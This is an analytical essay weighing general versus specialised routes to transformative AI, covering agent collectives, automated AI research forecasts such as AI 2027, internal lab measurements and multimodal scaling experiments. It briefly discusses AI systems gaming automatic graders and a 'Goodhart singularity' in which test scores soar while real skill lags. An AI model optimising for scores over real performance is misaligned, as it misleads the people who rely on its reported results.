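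Transformative AI that emerges from a network of specialised agents might also arrive without anyone noticing. A company can test a new model before release, but nobody releases a network of agents with many owners, so there is no equivalent point at which to test it. The main sign proposed by Tomašev and colleagues is that groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental skills. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new combinations of agents produce a new kind of ability. They could also map which agents communicate and look for stable, busy clusters. If the change is gradual, the rate at which these abilities grow may be more informative than any threshold.

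A group of specialised agents may outperform a single member only because it has more tools and computing power. A fair comparison would give the best single agent the same tools and computing power. If the group still did better, its variety of skills would be the likely explanation.

### Collectives whose members are already general

Genewein and colleagues treat collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger scale, new algorithms and AI that improves AI. They use AGI to mean, roughly, AI that matches a median person at most mental tasks, and superintelligence to mean AI that outperforms large groups of experts, such as tens of thousands of people working on one problem for ten years. They suggest that many AGI agents could form a "group agent", such as a fully automated company, with abilities that none of its members has.

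Human organisations need layers of management because a chief executive can talk to only a limited number of people. An AI chief executive could in principle communicate with every worker directly. AI agents can also exchange information much faster than people, and an organisation that needed more of a certain kind of specialist could train one and copy it.

The ability to copy a model complicates the case for variety. Groups of people gain from working in parallel and from having different skills. Ten copies of one model can search ten databases in a tenth of the time, but if the model misses a patent problem, all ten copies will miss it. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical language models can gain from working together, beyond saving time. They write that specialisation in current collectives is often superficial. The "lawyer" and the "chemist"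 may be the same general model with different instructions, and the gains often come from parallel work.

One advantage of identical copies is that they can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, which networks with different designs cannot do. Tomašev and colleagues add that copies of one base model are less likely to work against each other. Real specialisation could become more important later. Genewein and colleagues describe a cycle in which division of labour saves computing power, the saved power is used to run more agents, and the larger group can divide its work more finely. They think there are arguments both for and against this mattering much for AI.

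The members of these groups have human-level general ability from the start, so this route combines broad models into a composite system. It supports the view that the first superintelligence could have many parts, but not the view that narrow systems will come before general ones.

### A mathematical argument for routing

A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning claims to prove that systems of agents have a large advantage over single models. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, begin with what happens when one network has to learn several different tasks. Task *k* makes up a fraction α*ₖ* of the work and has its own loss, *Lₖ*. A specialist can use the weights θ*ₖ* that are best for its task. A single network has to use one set of weights, θ, for all of them. Its extra loss is then approximately

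Σ*ₖ* (α*ₖ*/2) (θ − θ*ₖ*)ᵀ *Hₖ* (θ − θ*ₖ*),

where *Hₖ* measures how steeply the loss on task *k* rises as the weights move away from their best values. They call this penalty the "Average Trap".

Suppose a model has one adjustable weight, θ, and there are two equally common tasks. The loss is θ² on the first task and 9(θ − 1)² on the second. Two specialised models can each reach zero loss, one with θ = 0 and the other with θ = 1. A single model for both tasks has the lowest average loss at θ = 0.9, where its loss is 0.81 on the first task and 0.09 on the second. The shared value is close to the best value for the task whose loss rises faster, so performance on the other task suffers.

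The trap disappears if the network has a second weight and uses one for each task. The network must then identify the task from the input, but a router needs the same information. The proof also assumes that the best weights for different tasks do not coincide. Large networks usually have many equally good settings for a task, and some may also be good for other tasks. Dalla Riva's theorem reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that a generalist with no excess loss exists. The two results differ mainly in whether they assume the network has enough capacity for all the tasks, and neither shows whether a real model does.

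The other main result from Liao and colleagues concerns the amount of training data. If an answer can depend on *D* independent quantities, they put the error of a single learner with *N* examples at roughly *N*^(−1/*D*). If the work splits into *K* tasks that each depend on at most *d* quantities, they put the error of a group of specialists at roughly *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*). With *D* = 12 and *d* = 3, halving the error takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as much data for the single learner and 2³ = 8 times as much for the specialists.

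This difference is enormous, but the comparison is uneven. The paper gives the specialists the correct division of the tasks and a router that makes almost no mistakes, but assumes the single learner has no information about the structure of the problem and so needs examples from across the whole 12-dimensional space. Yet the paper also describes real-world tasks as occupying only small, low-dimensional regions of that space. Even a single learner that copied its answer from the most similar known example would need examples only from those regions, and it would need no router.

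Perfect separation between tasks is also a strong assumption for research. In a drug project, a toxicity result can change which molecule is worth making, and therefore which factory process is suitable. Each specialist also learns only from its own share of the data, so the calculation leaves out anything learned from one task that could help with another.

The mathematics does support the value of knowing how the work divides. But a single mixture-of-experts network can divide the work internally, so a developer cannot use the result to decide whether to build one network or several. Liao and colleagues also note that no single model leads on every benchmark, which is a practical reason to combine models. However, the models worth combining may all be broad, with different strengths.

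### Human experts as a precedent

*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) uses psychology to argue for specialised systems. Daniel Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, is replying to three researchers who argued that real intelligence means solving many problems with a few deep ideas. On their view, a huge collection of specialised calculators would not count as intelligent. Kilov answers that human experts are much closer to such a collection than people like to think.

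One of the experiments he cites asked people how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up his army and attacking along several roads at once. When participants had no hint that the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 found the solution. In another version, participants were told to use the story, and all of them found the solution.

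Experts' skills can be similarly narrow. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and strong bridge players adapted less well than weaker ones to arbitrary changes in the rules. Kilov concludes that experts look flexible because they have learned many separate patterns. If that counts as intelligence in people, he argues, an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules should count as general intelligence too.

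He extends this to creativity. On one theory, scientists produce many ideas without knowing which will work, and keep the few that do. The chance that any one work succeeds stays roughly constant over a career, so people who produce more have more successes. If this is right, a collection of narrow systems could make discoveries by trying enough things. But many copies of one broad model could do the same, and both would need a reliable way to recognise the good ideas.

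Human specialisation is a good reason not to demand more generality of machines than people have, but it has less bearing on which kind of AI will come first. Surgeons are narrow partly because a human life is too short to master every profession, whereas one network can train on the records of all of them. Drexler acknowledged that people must specialise because they learn slowly, though he thought similar considerations applied to machines. Human experts also start out as similar learners, with a shared language and a general education, before they specialise. That resembles fine-tuning a broad model more than training separate models from scratch.

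A more sweeping argument is that human generality is an illusion. On this view, people seem general to one another because they rarely notice the tasks that no human can do, so AI developers would do better to aim for superhuman skill at chosen tasks. The No Free Lunch theorem, which Liao and colleagues cite, offers less support for this than it appears to. It implies that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every conceivable problem, but most of those problems have no pattern and nobody needs them solved. A system can do badly at them and still be general across the problems that arise in science and work.

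Drexler pointed out that people call a child intelligent for the ability to learn, but call an expert intelligent for the ability to perform. The studies of surgeons and bridge players mainly show that performance is narrow, and they don't show how many different professions the same person could have learned. An AI developer who wants superhuman skill in many fields could therefore accept the case for specialised performance and still look for one broad learner to produce it.

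### Errors across hand-offs

Every composite system has to pass work between its parts, and something can be lost at each transfer. If a job has *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, and failures are independent and uncorrected, the whole job succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A job with ten steps, each 95 per cent reliable, succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.

| Number of steps | 95 per cent reliable | 99 per cent reliable | 99.9 per cent reliable |
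|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 per cent | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 50 | 8 per cent | 61 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 100 | 0.6 per cent | 37 per cent | 90 per cent |

The same arithmetic applies to a single model that takes ten steps, so the table alone is not an argument against specialists. Specialists do better if their extra skill outweighs the errors made in transferring work to them. Suppose a generalist does each step correctly 97 per cent of the time and a specialist 99 per cent, but 3 per cent of the transfers to specialists lose something essential. Each specialised step then works 0.99 × 0.97 = 96 per cent of the time. Over ten steps, the specialists succeed about 67 per cent of the time and the generalist about 74 per cent. With these figures for skill, the specialists do better only if at least 98 per cent of the transfers succeed.

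Transferring a task from a general model to a specialised system is worthwhile when the specialised system is much better at it, even if the transfer is clumsy. This would be the case if a general model predicted a protein's shape correctly half the time and a specialised program did so 95 per cent of the time. Composite systems are therefore most attractive for jobs with a few difficult, clearly defined steps, and less attractive for long projects in which every step depends on details from the earlier ones.

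Checking each step can prevent many of these failures. In the earlier example of ten steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer that catches 80 per cent of the failures and allows one more attempt raises the success rate to 98.8 per cent for each step and about 89 per cent for the whole job. The reviewer has to notice mistakes that the worker missed, which is difficult if both are copies of one model with the same blind spots. If it catches only 30 per cent, the job succeeds about 69 per cent of the time. Drexler counted independent reviewers among the main benefits of a varied collection of services. A developer could get this benefit by adding one separately trained checker to a broad model, without dividing the rest of the work among specialists.

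## Arguments that superhuman AI research comes before other skills

The first transformative system may be a broad model that is superhuman only at writing software and doing AI research. It could discuss law or biology, but a good lawyer or biologist would still do better work in their own field. People who expect this outcome think these two skills would be enough, because the model could build successors that acquired other skills. This view combines Cotra's broad training with the concentrated skill that advocates of specialised systems expect.

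The best-known version of this argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a company automates its coding, then the rest of its research, and reaches superintelligence soon afterwards.

### Why code comes first

A public code repository contains the finished program and usually the changes that led to it, so a network that learns to predict those files is learning to program. Most occupations other than programming leave behind only descriptions of the work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) compares training on such descriptions to training a chess program on commentary without any games.

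Software also suits the automatic scoring that taught R1 to reason, because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests and measure how fast it runs. Parts of AI research can be scored automatically too, since researchers can use the loss to check whether a new training method improved a network's predictions. AI companies also use their own coding models all day, so they quickly see where the models fail.

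These automatic marks are imperfect. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, also thinks the advantage shrinks as projects get longer, because coding work that takes months gives little feedback on intermediate steps, the same problem Cotra's critic saw in science. Steve Newman's *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* summarises the exchange in which Lifland made this point. If Lifland is right, AI will automate all of a company's coding only shortly before it masters skills that are harder to check, and its abilities will be less uneven than this position assumes.

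### From automated coder to superintelligence

The main milestone in *AI 2027* is the *superhuman coder*. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI that a company could run as 30 agents for every research engineer it employs, using 5 per cent of its computing power. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers building experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

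The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which updates the scenario's forecasts, starts from a less demanding milestone, the automated coder. It treats *research taste* as a separate skill, meaning the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | How it leads to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all human coders, using 5 per cent of the company's computing power, and keep the project going as fast as human coders would without AI | Experiments take less time to build, so AI research speeds up and produces models with better taste |
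| Superhuman AI researcher | Also match the best human researcher's taste, which makes human researchers unnecessary | AI does all the research, and better taste makes each experiment more useful |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | The research also improves skills outside AI research |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The same process continues |
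| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best and the median professional | This is the last milestone |

To make the gaps precise, the AI Futures Project places an AI on the distribution of human researchers and counts its standard deviations above the median, *s*. A superintelligent AI researcher must satisfy

*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × [*s*(best) − *s*(median)].

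Since *s*(median) is zero, the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the best researcher is. If the best researcher is 2.5 standard deviations above the median (roughly the top one in 160), the AI has to be 7.5 standard deviations above it.

The least certain step in the argument is from AI research to other skills. The AI Futures Project admits that its model handles this step very roughly. It counts an AI as matching top experts if the AI could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources. An AI could therefore pass this test without already knowing how to do most of those jobs, if it could learn them quickly.

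### How strong the feedback is

Faster coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for computer chips. In the AI Futures Model, a very rapid rise to superintelligence therefore usually depends on research taste. If only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes *b* times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and *b* is 0.7, five doublings take 2.8 years and an endless series would finish within 3.4 years, so only the limits of intelligence would stop the acceleration. If *b* is 1.2, five doublings take 7.4 years, and each is slower than the last. The model's median value is about 1.2, but *b* is below 1 in 38 per cent of its simulations. More computing power and better coding would add to the speed in either case.

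Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, built a simpler version without separate research taste. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, AI never automates the last part of the work. If it handles a fraction *f* of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and

research output = (human labour / (1 − *f*))^α × (computing power)^ζ.

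The exponents α and ζ set how much output rises with labour and computing power, respectively. With α = 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, raising automation from zero to 99 per cent multiplies the labour term by 100 but output by about 3.2. Much of the growth he projects therefore comes from more computing power. In most of his simulations, research output still rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, which he considers clearly transformative. On these assumptions, AI could transform the world while people still did a small part of the research.

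Newman had argued that small gaps could matter much more. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he imagined that AI research consisted of 200 activities and that AI gave little help with ten of them. By Amdahl's law, those ten would limit the speed-up to 100-fold if they made up 1 per cent of the work, and to 20-fold if they made up 5 per cent, in line with their share of the 200 activities. *AI 2027* had discussed speed-ups of 250-fold and more. Newman withdrew the objection after learning that the scenario's milestones require AI to help with every activity that would otherwise hold research back. He then thought the milestones might take longer to reach.

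Estimates of the feedback rest on weak evidence. They depend on the *returns to research*, meaning how much software improves as research effort increases. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement between experts to flawed data and models for this quantity. The AI Futures Project says many of its parameter values are intuitive guesses.

### How many skills an AI researcher needs

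Superhuman AI research may itself require a broad range of skills. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that a superhuman AI researcher would have to beat humans at "basically everything except vision". He later qualified this, saying that the AI would probably need to compete with the best experts at nearly everything apart from vision, and exceed them at the central parts of AI research. Newman pointed out that developing a model also involves collecting data, writing evaluations and building simulated environments for training, and that a medical model may require help from doctors.

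Lifland gave two reasons to expect a superhuman AI researcher to be good at other work too. An AI that can manage long research projects in varied situations has learned habits of planning and self-correction that should carry over. An AI that learns from very few examples could also pick up the facts of a new field quickly.

However, a researcher doesn't need a skill to improve it in a model. Engineers have made language models better at poetry without being great poets, because they had poems to train on and readers to judge the results. An AI with poor eyesight could likewise improve an image model by training it on labelled pictures and comparing test scores. Vision would still help with charts and screenshots, but software can often supply the underlying numbers as text. The first superhuman AI researcher could therefore handle little more than text and code, and have no physical ability.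 If Greenblatt is right about the other skills, though, it would be close to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, and calling its skill "concentrated" would be misleading.

### Reed's objection

Reed doubts that a data centre of automated AI researchers, largely cut off from the economy, would quickly produce AI that excels at everything else. He expects a "Goodhart singularity", in which scores on a company's tests would soar while its AI's skill outside the laboratory lagged behind. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

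#### Skills need practice

Reed's premise is that an AI gets good at most things only by practising them. Much recent progress has come from *training environments*, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. Mechanize, a company that makes them, describes one engineer spending a week on an environment to correct a single observed failure. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes developers putting all their effort into a benchmark once they notice it has become achievable. Reed argues that if reinforcement learning produced broad skill by itself, AI companies would have shown this by now.

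The pattern may also exist because direct practice is the quickest way to improve a product, even when some of the skill transfers. One reader cited *grokking*, where a network shows little sign of generalising for much of a long training run and then suddenly generalises. GPT-6 Astra's later success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also counts against a strict version of the premise, although OpenAI may have trained it on similar games.

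Automated coders could also build the environments. The 6,000 agents in the earlier example would do 180,000 engineer-weeks of work every week. The hard part would then be knowing what counts as success in each environment, which Reed's other premises suggest is often impossible from inside a data centre.

#### The records do not exist

Reed argues that AI companies lack the data to train models on most tasks. No public archive of successful investment negotiations, with every step recorded, compares to the archive of software. He gives the example of the card game Dominion. Training has taught Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write persuasively about the game but has not prepared it well to win. His premise is most convincing for work that people do by hand or in conversation. Office work leaves documents, emails and spreadsheets, but most of these belong to employers, who would have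 to agree to share them.

The usual reply is that AI will learn to use data more efficiently. Reed answers that efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. That is true inside the data centre, but efficiency would still matter once the AI began a real job. If a current model needs 50,000 attempts to learn a task and a better one needs 50, a single willing customer might provide those 50. A short trial could then replace the slow spread through the economy that Reed expects.

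#### Simulation and learning on the job

Reed also rejects simulation as a substitute, arguing that automated researchers would struggle to grade simulated attempts at tasks they did not yet understand. He adds that some information exists only after people have acted. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that customers reveal what they want through their choices, which even a perfect simulator could not predict.

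This argument about markets fits running a company or winning an election much better than it fits science, because studying molecules doesn't require learning people's preferences. Curing Alzheimer's disease, one of Reed's examples, would require laboratory work and clinical trials, but those don't depend on AI first spreading through shops and offices. The premise therefore matters less for Karnofsky's science condition than for his condition about replacing most human labour.

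Another reply appeals to *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning while working. An AI with this ability could be deployed without knowing how to do most jobs and then master them through work. Reed doubts that researchers could develop a good method for continual learning without a varied set of real problems to test it on. They could test it on games, software and old scientific data, holding back whole subjects to see how quickly the AI learned them, but success there might not carry over to negotiating or managing people. Kokotajlo suggests that pooling what many deployed agents learn could make up for inefficient learning, but this requires deploying the agents first.

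Reed concludes that superhuman skill outside coding will come mostly through deployment, or through AI companies recreating parts of the economy, for instance by building factories where workers wear cameras and motion sensors. Companies may take over one industry at a time. Superhuman AI research could still come first, but AI's abilities would then stay uneven for longer and improve field by field. However, companies are already deploying their models, so they can collect some of the data for these skills before they finish automating research. Anthropic expects the skills of automated AI researchers to transfer to the rest of science. Reed disputes this, and Anthropic has not yet tested it directly.

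### Measurements inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies published internal measurements in 2026. In the most ambitious test in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a team of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100 per cent matched the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

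OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

| Company and measure | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80 per cent in May 2026 | Counts lines of code, whatever their importance |
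| Anthropic: speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person reaches 4-fold in four to eight hours | Depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves |
| Anthropic: research staff's estimates of their own output with AI | Median of 4 times their output without it | Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower |
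| Anthropic: the AI safety problem | 97 per cent for agents, 23 per cent for people | People chose the problem and the scoring; the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models |
| OpenAI: agents' working time | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August 2026 | Measures activity, which may not translate into research progress |
| OpenAI: successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | Over half needed at least one human intervention | An AI classifier judged success |

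The 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) warns against reading it as the number of researchers the agents could replace. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also warned that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

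Anthropic's evidence on research taste is much thinner. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. This selection of moments favoured the models. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If a project contained equal numbers of both kinds, the model would have the better idea in roughly four cases out of ten.

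Neither company has shown that it has an automated coder, which would require removing every human coder without slowing the work. A superhuman AI researcher is further away. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge the results, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. These figures support the view that AI becomes good at carrying out research before it becomes good at choosing what to research.

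### A possible successor to the transformer

An automated researcher might replace the design it was built on. It could propose a new kind of network, write the code, train a small version and compare its loss with that of a transformer given the same computing power. Designs that did better would go on to larger tests. A computer can score each step, so AI should do well early at this part of research. However, a design might do better only at small scale. Anthropic's safety agents had a similar problem when their result didn't carry over cleanly to production models. Large tests are also expensive, even for a very capable researcher.

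Kokotajlo considers continual learning and data efficiency the most plausible limits of current systems. He suspects that scaled-up versions could automate nearly all AI research without overcoming either limit, and that new designs would begin to arrive soon after. If so, the first superhuman AI researcher would be a transformer trained mainly on text and code, while the AI that transforms medicine or manufacturing could be a different kind of system. The AI researcher might also build many specialised systems, since automated coding would make each one cheaper to build. Evidence about what transformers can learn would then help predict what the first researcher could do, but would be a poor guide to the systems it built.

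People could also invent a new design before AI does. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something's age predicts how much longer it will last. A design that is *A* years old has an *A* / (*A* + *t*) chance of lasting at least another *t* years. The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. This estimate depends only on the transformer's age, and Alexander thinks that growing numbers of researchers, and eventually AI researchers, could shorten the wait. He adds that scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, whereas a company could now give a new design enormous computing power at once. But he thinks companies won't risk switching while larger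 language models keep getting better. In that case, a superhuman AI researcher might spend its early months improving transformers.

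## Experiments on training one model across fields and modalities

Much of the disagreement described so far depends on how much knowledge different skills share. Researchers can measure this by training two networks that differ only in their data. Transfer is positive if a network trained on pictures and text handles text better than one trained on the same text alone, and negative if it handles text worse. Few experiments change only the data, because extra data usually comes with extra computing power and broad models are often bigger.

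### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single transformer that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning, conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The team turned words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into tokens, and trained the network, which had 1.2 billion weights, to predict the words and actions. About 85 per cent of the training examples came from games and other control tasks, mostly as recordings of specialised agents, so Gato learned many of its skills by imitating specialists.

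On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato scored over halfway between random behaviour and the expert it had imitated. This showed that one set of weights could hold hundreds of unrelated skills, but not that learning one skill improved another. A network of the same design and size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44 of 51 games, while Gato did so at 23. At this size, breadth came with weaker Atari performance, although Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training examples, so part of the gap may reflect less training on the games.

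The researchers tested transfer directly by leaving four tasks out of training and then fine-tuning smaller networks, with 364 million weights, on a few demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the remaining data gave the best results for swinging up a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly job. Earlier training on only text and images made no difference to the pole task and worsened results on the assembly task. It helped with collecting apples in a three-dimensional maze, perhaps because the maze looks a little like a photograph. A network with no earlier training did best at learning the Atari game Boxing.

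Gato's most striking gain was in controlling a robot arm. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, against 0.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch. But Gato had already trained on thousands of recordings of the same arm stacking red on blue, and its fine-tuning also included some simulated demonstrations. The result shows transfer between closely related tasks and provides little evidence about transfer between robots with different bodies.

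### A scaling law for two modalities

Competition between skills might fade as networks grow. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the size of a network and the amount of data. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran over 250 experiments with networks of 8 million to 30 billion weights and 5 to 100 billion tokens. They used text, code, images, captioned images, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of symbols. For a single modality *j*, their law is

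*L*(*N*, *D*ⱼ) = *E*ⱼ + *A*ⱼ / *N*^(αⱼ) + *B*ⱼ / |*D*ⱼ|^(βⱼ).

*N* is the number of weights and |*D*ⱼ| is the number of training tokens. *E*ⱼ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. The next term is the extra loss from a finite network, where *A*ⱼ scales this loss and αⱼ sets how fast it shrinks as the network grows. *B*ⱼ and βⱼ do the same for the extra loss from finite data. The fitted α was 0.37 for code and 0.13 for images, so doubling the number of weights cuts the extra loss from a finite network by about 23 per cent for code but only 9 per cent for images.

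For one network that learns from equal amounts of modalities *i* and *j*, the law becomes

*L*(*N*, *D*ᵢ, *D*ⱼ) = [*L*(*N*, *D*ᵢ) + *L*(*N*, *D*ⱼ)] / 2 − *C*ᵢⱼ + *A*ᵢⱼ / *N*^(αᵢⱼ) + *B*ᵢⱼ / (|*D*ᵢ| + |*D*ⱼ|)^(βᵢⱼ).

The bracket divided by two is the average loss of two separate networks. *C*ᵢⱼ is the most that training on both modalities together can reduce that loss. The last two terms measure competition between the modalities, with *A*ᵢⱼ, αᵢⱼ, *B*ᵢⱼ and βᵢⱼ fitted separately for each pair. These two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, while *C*ᵢⱼ stays the same. Joint training gives a lower loss than the separate networks' average when *C*ᵢⱼ is larger than the sum of the competition terms. Aghajanyan's team call the point where *C*ᵢⱼ equals that sum the *competition barrier*.

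As an example with invented constants, let *C* = 0.12, *A* = 20, *B* = 25 and both exponents be 0.25, with 62.5 billion tokens in total. The fourth root of 62.5 billion is 500, so competition from limited data adds 25/500 = 0.05.

| Weights in the network | Added by limited size | Added by limited data | Removed by mutual help | Net change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20/100 = 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.13 |
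| 1.6 billion | 20/200 = 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | +0.03 |
| 25.6 billion | 20/400 = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

At the two smaller sizes, two separate networks would predict better than one combined network, but above about 6.7 billion weights the combined network predicts better.

Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that, for speech and text, crossing the barrier with the least compute would take about 28 billion weights and 45 billion tokens. They then trained networks with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion weights on about 50 billion tokens, and the largest crossed it. Even matching two separate networks of that size would have been a saving, since together they have twice as many weights. However, the result covers only one pair of modalities and one run beyond the barrier. The smaller networks also learned unevenly. In one run with 2.7 billion weights, predictions of speech stopped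 improving for about 15,000 training steps.

In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) object that multimodal scaling laws ignore how many examples contain both modalities. In one of their tests, a network had to add a digit in a picture to a digit in a recording and give the last digit of the sum, so neither input was useful without the other. Adding unpaired pictures and recordings never improved its answers. Adding matched pairs did, but only once the network had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times in total. It therefore needed 4,000 pairs if it saw each one ten times, but only 2,900 if it saw each one 20 times.

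The networks were small classifiers with at most 210 million weights, so the thresholds will not apply to large models, though the distinction probably will. For example, a company could own huge archives of protein structures and scientific papers but have too few examples linking the two for a model to learn what neither archive contains by itself.

### Combining modalities early or late

Many developers add image input to a language model by attaching a separately trained vision network. This is called *late fusion*, because the image passes through its own network before being combined with the text. In *early fusion*, image patches and words enter the same transformer at the first layer. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models, most with 300 million to 4 billion active weights, to compare designs. "Native" means that a model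 learns from all its modalities from the beginning. The usual training mixture was 45 per cent captioned images, 45 per cent documents with images among the text, and 10 per cent plain text.

In both designs, the best achievable loss fell roughly in proportion to (computing power)^−0.049, so ten times as much computing power lowered it by about 11 per cent. This is close to the rate OpenAI had found for GPT-3 on text alone. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, but the difference faded as they grew. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory. After fine-tuning on questions about pictures, models with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.6 per cent with early fusion and 46.8 per cent with late fusion. A separate vision network therefore gave no advantage to developers starting from scratch, though it was convenient for those who already had a language model.

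A mixture-of-experts version, which used one of eight experts for each token, did better still, at 48.2 per cent. Nobody assigned the experts to modalities, but many in the first and last layers came to handle mainly images or mainly text, while those in the middle layers more often handled both. This learned division also beat a fixed one with an image expert and a text expert. Specialisation therefore helped without requiring separate models. The mixture's advantage over an ordinary network shrank as both grew.

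### Whether pictures, video and sound improve reasoning in text

*More Than Seeing* (2026) tests whether training on pictures improves a model's handling of text, which Shukor and colleagues did not test because all their native models learned from both. It compares matched training runs in which one model trained on the pictures in its data and the other trained with the visual content removed. The loss on text followed nearly the same curve in both, and so did the average score on 15 text benchmarks. The models trained on pictures scored higher in coding, general understanding and commonsense reasoning. Since the averages stayed so close, these gains must have been small or offset by losses in knowledge, mathematics or logic.

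In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models of up to 3 billion active weights on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. Adding the multimodal data hardly changed average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks, but it made the models better at spatial puzzles posed entirely in words. This is transfer from one modality to another, in the skill where one would most expect pictures to help.

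Their estimates also show how much more computing power a model needs to reach a given text loss when it trains on images as well as text. With 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 of text, the model used about 10 per cent less computing power on the text itself. Including the multimodal tokens, the total was 0.899 × 1.3 = 1.169 times that of a text-only model, or 16.9 per cent more. With 10 multimodal tokens per 100 of text, the total was 4.7 per cent more. In return, the developer gets a model that can also process images. Some of the apparent help from images may come from the text around them, since the multimodal data included captions and illustrated documents.

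Captions can also do harm. For *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion active weights on 520 billion tokens of text and another 520 billion of multimodal data. They measured *perplexity*, which rises and falls with the loss. The model trained with unlabelled video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than a model trained on the same amount of text alone. The model trained with captioned images did worse than those trained on any of the other mixtures. The researchers suspect that the cause was the wording of the captions, which is unlike most writing, rather than the pictures. On a less familiar collection of notes, all the multimodal models did slightly worse than the text-only one. Perplexity isn't a test of reasoning, so the video result is only a hint.

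Adding vision to a finished language model carries a different risk, because the new training can erase old skills. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), 70 per cent of the later training data was text, and every method kept the average text score within a point of a text-only control. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports a worse outcome for Basque, using 173,000 training examples, of which only 17 per cent were text alone. These text-only examples reduced the damage, but the models were still considerably worse at Basque text than before the image training. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the text share, but forgetting plausibly explains the gap. In the Basque experiment, text-only examples also improved the models' answers about pictures, apparently by helping to transfer visual skills learned in English.

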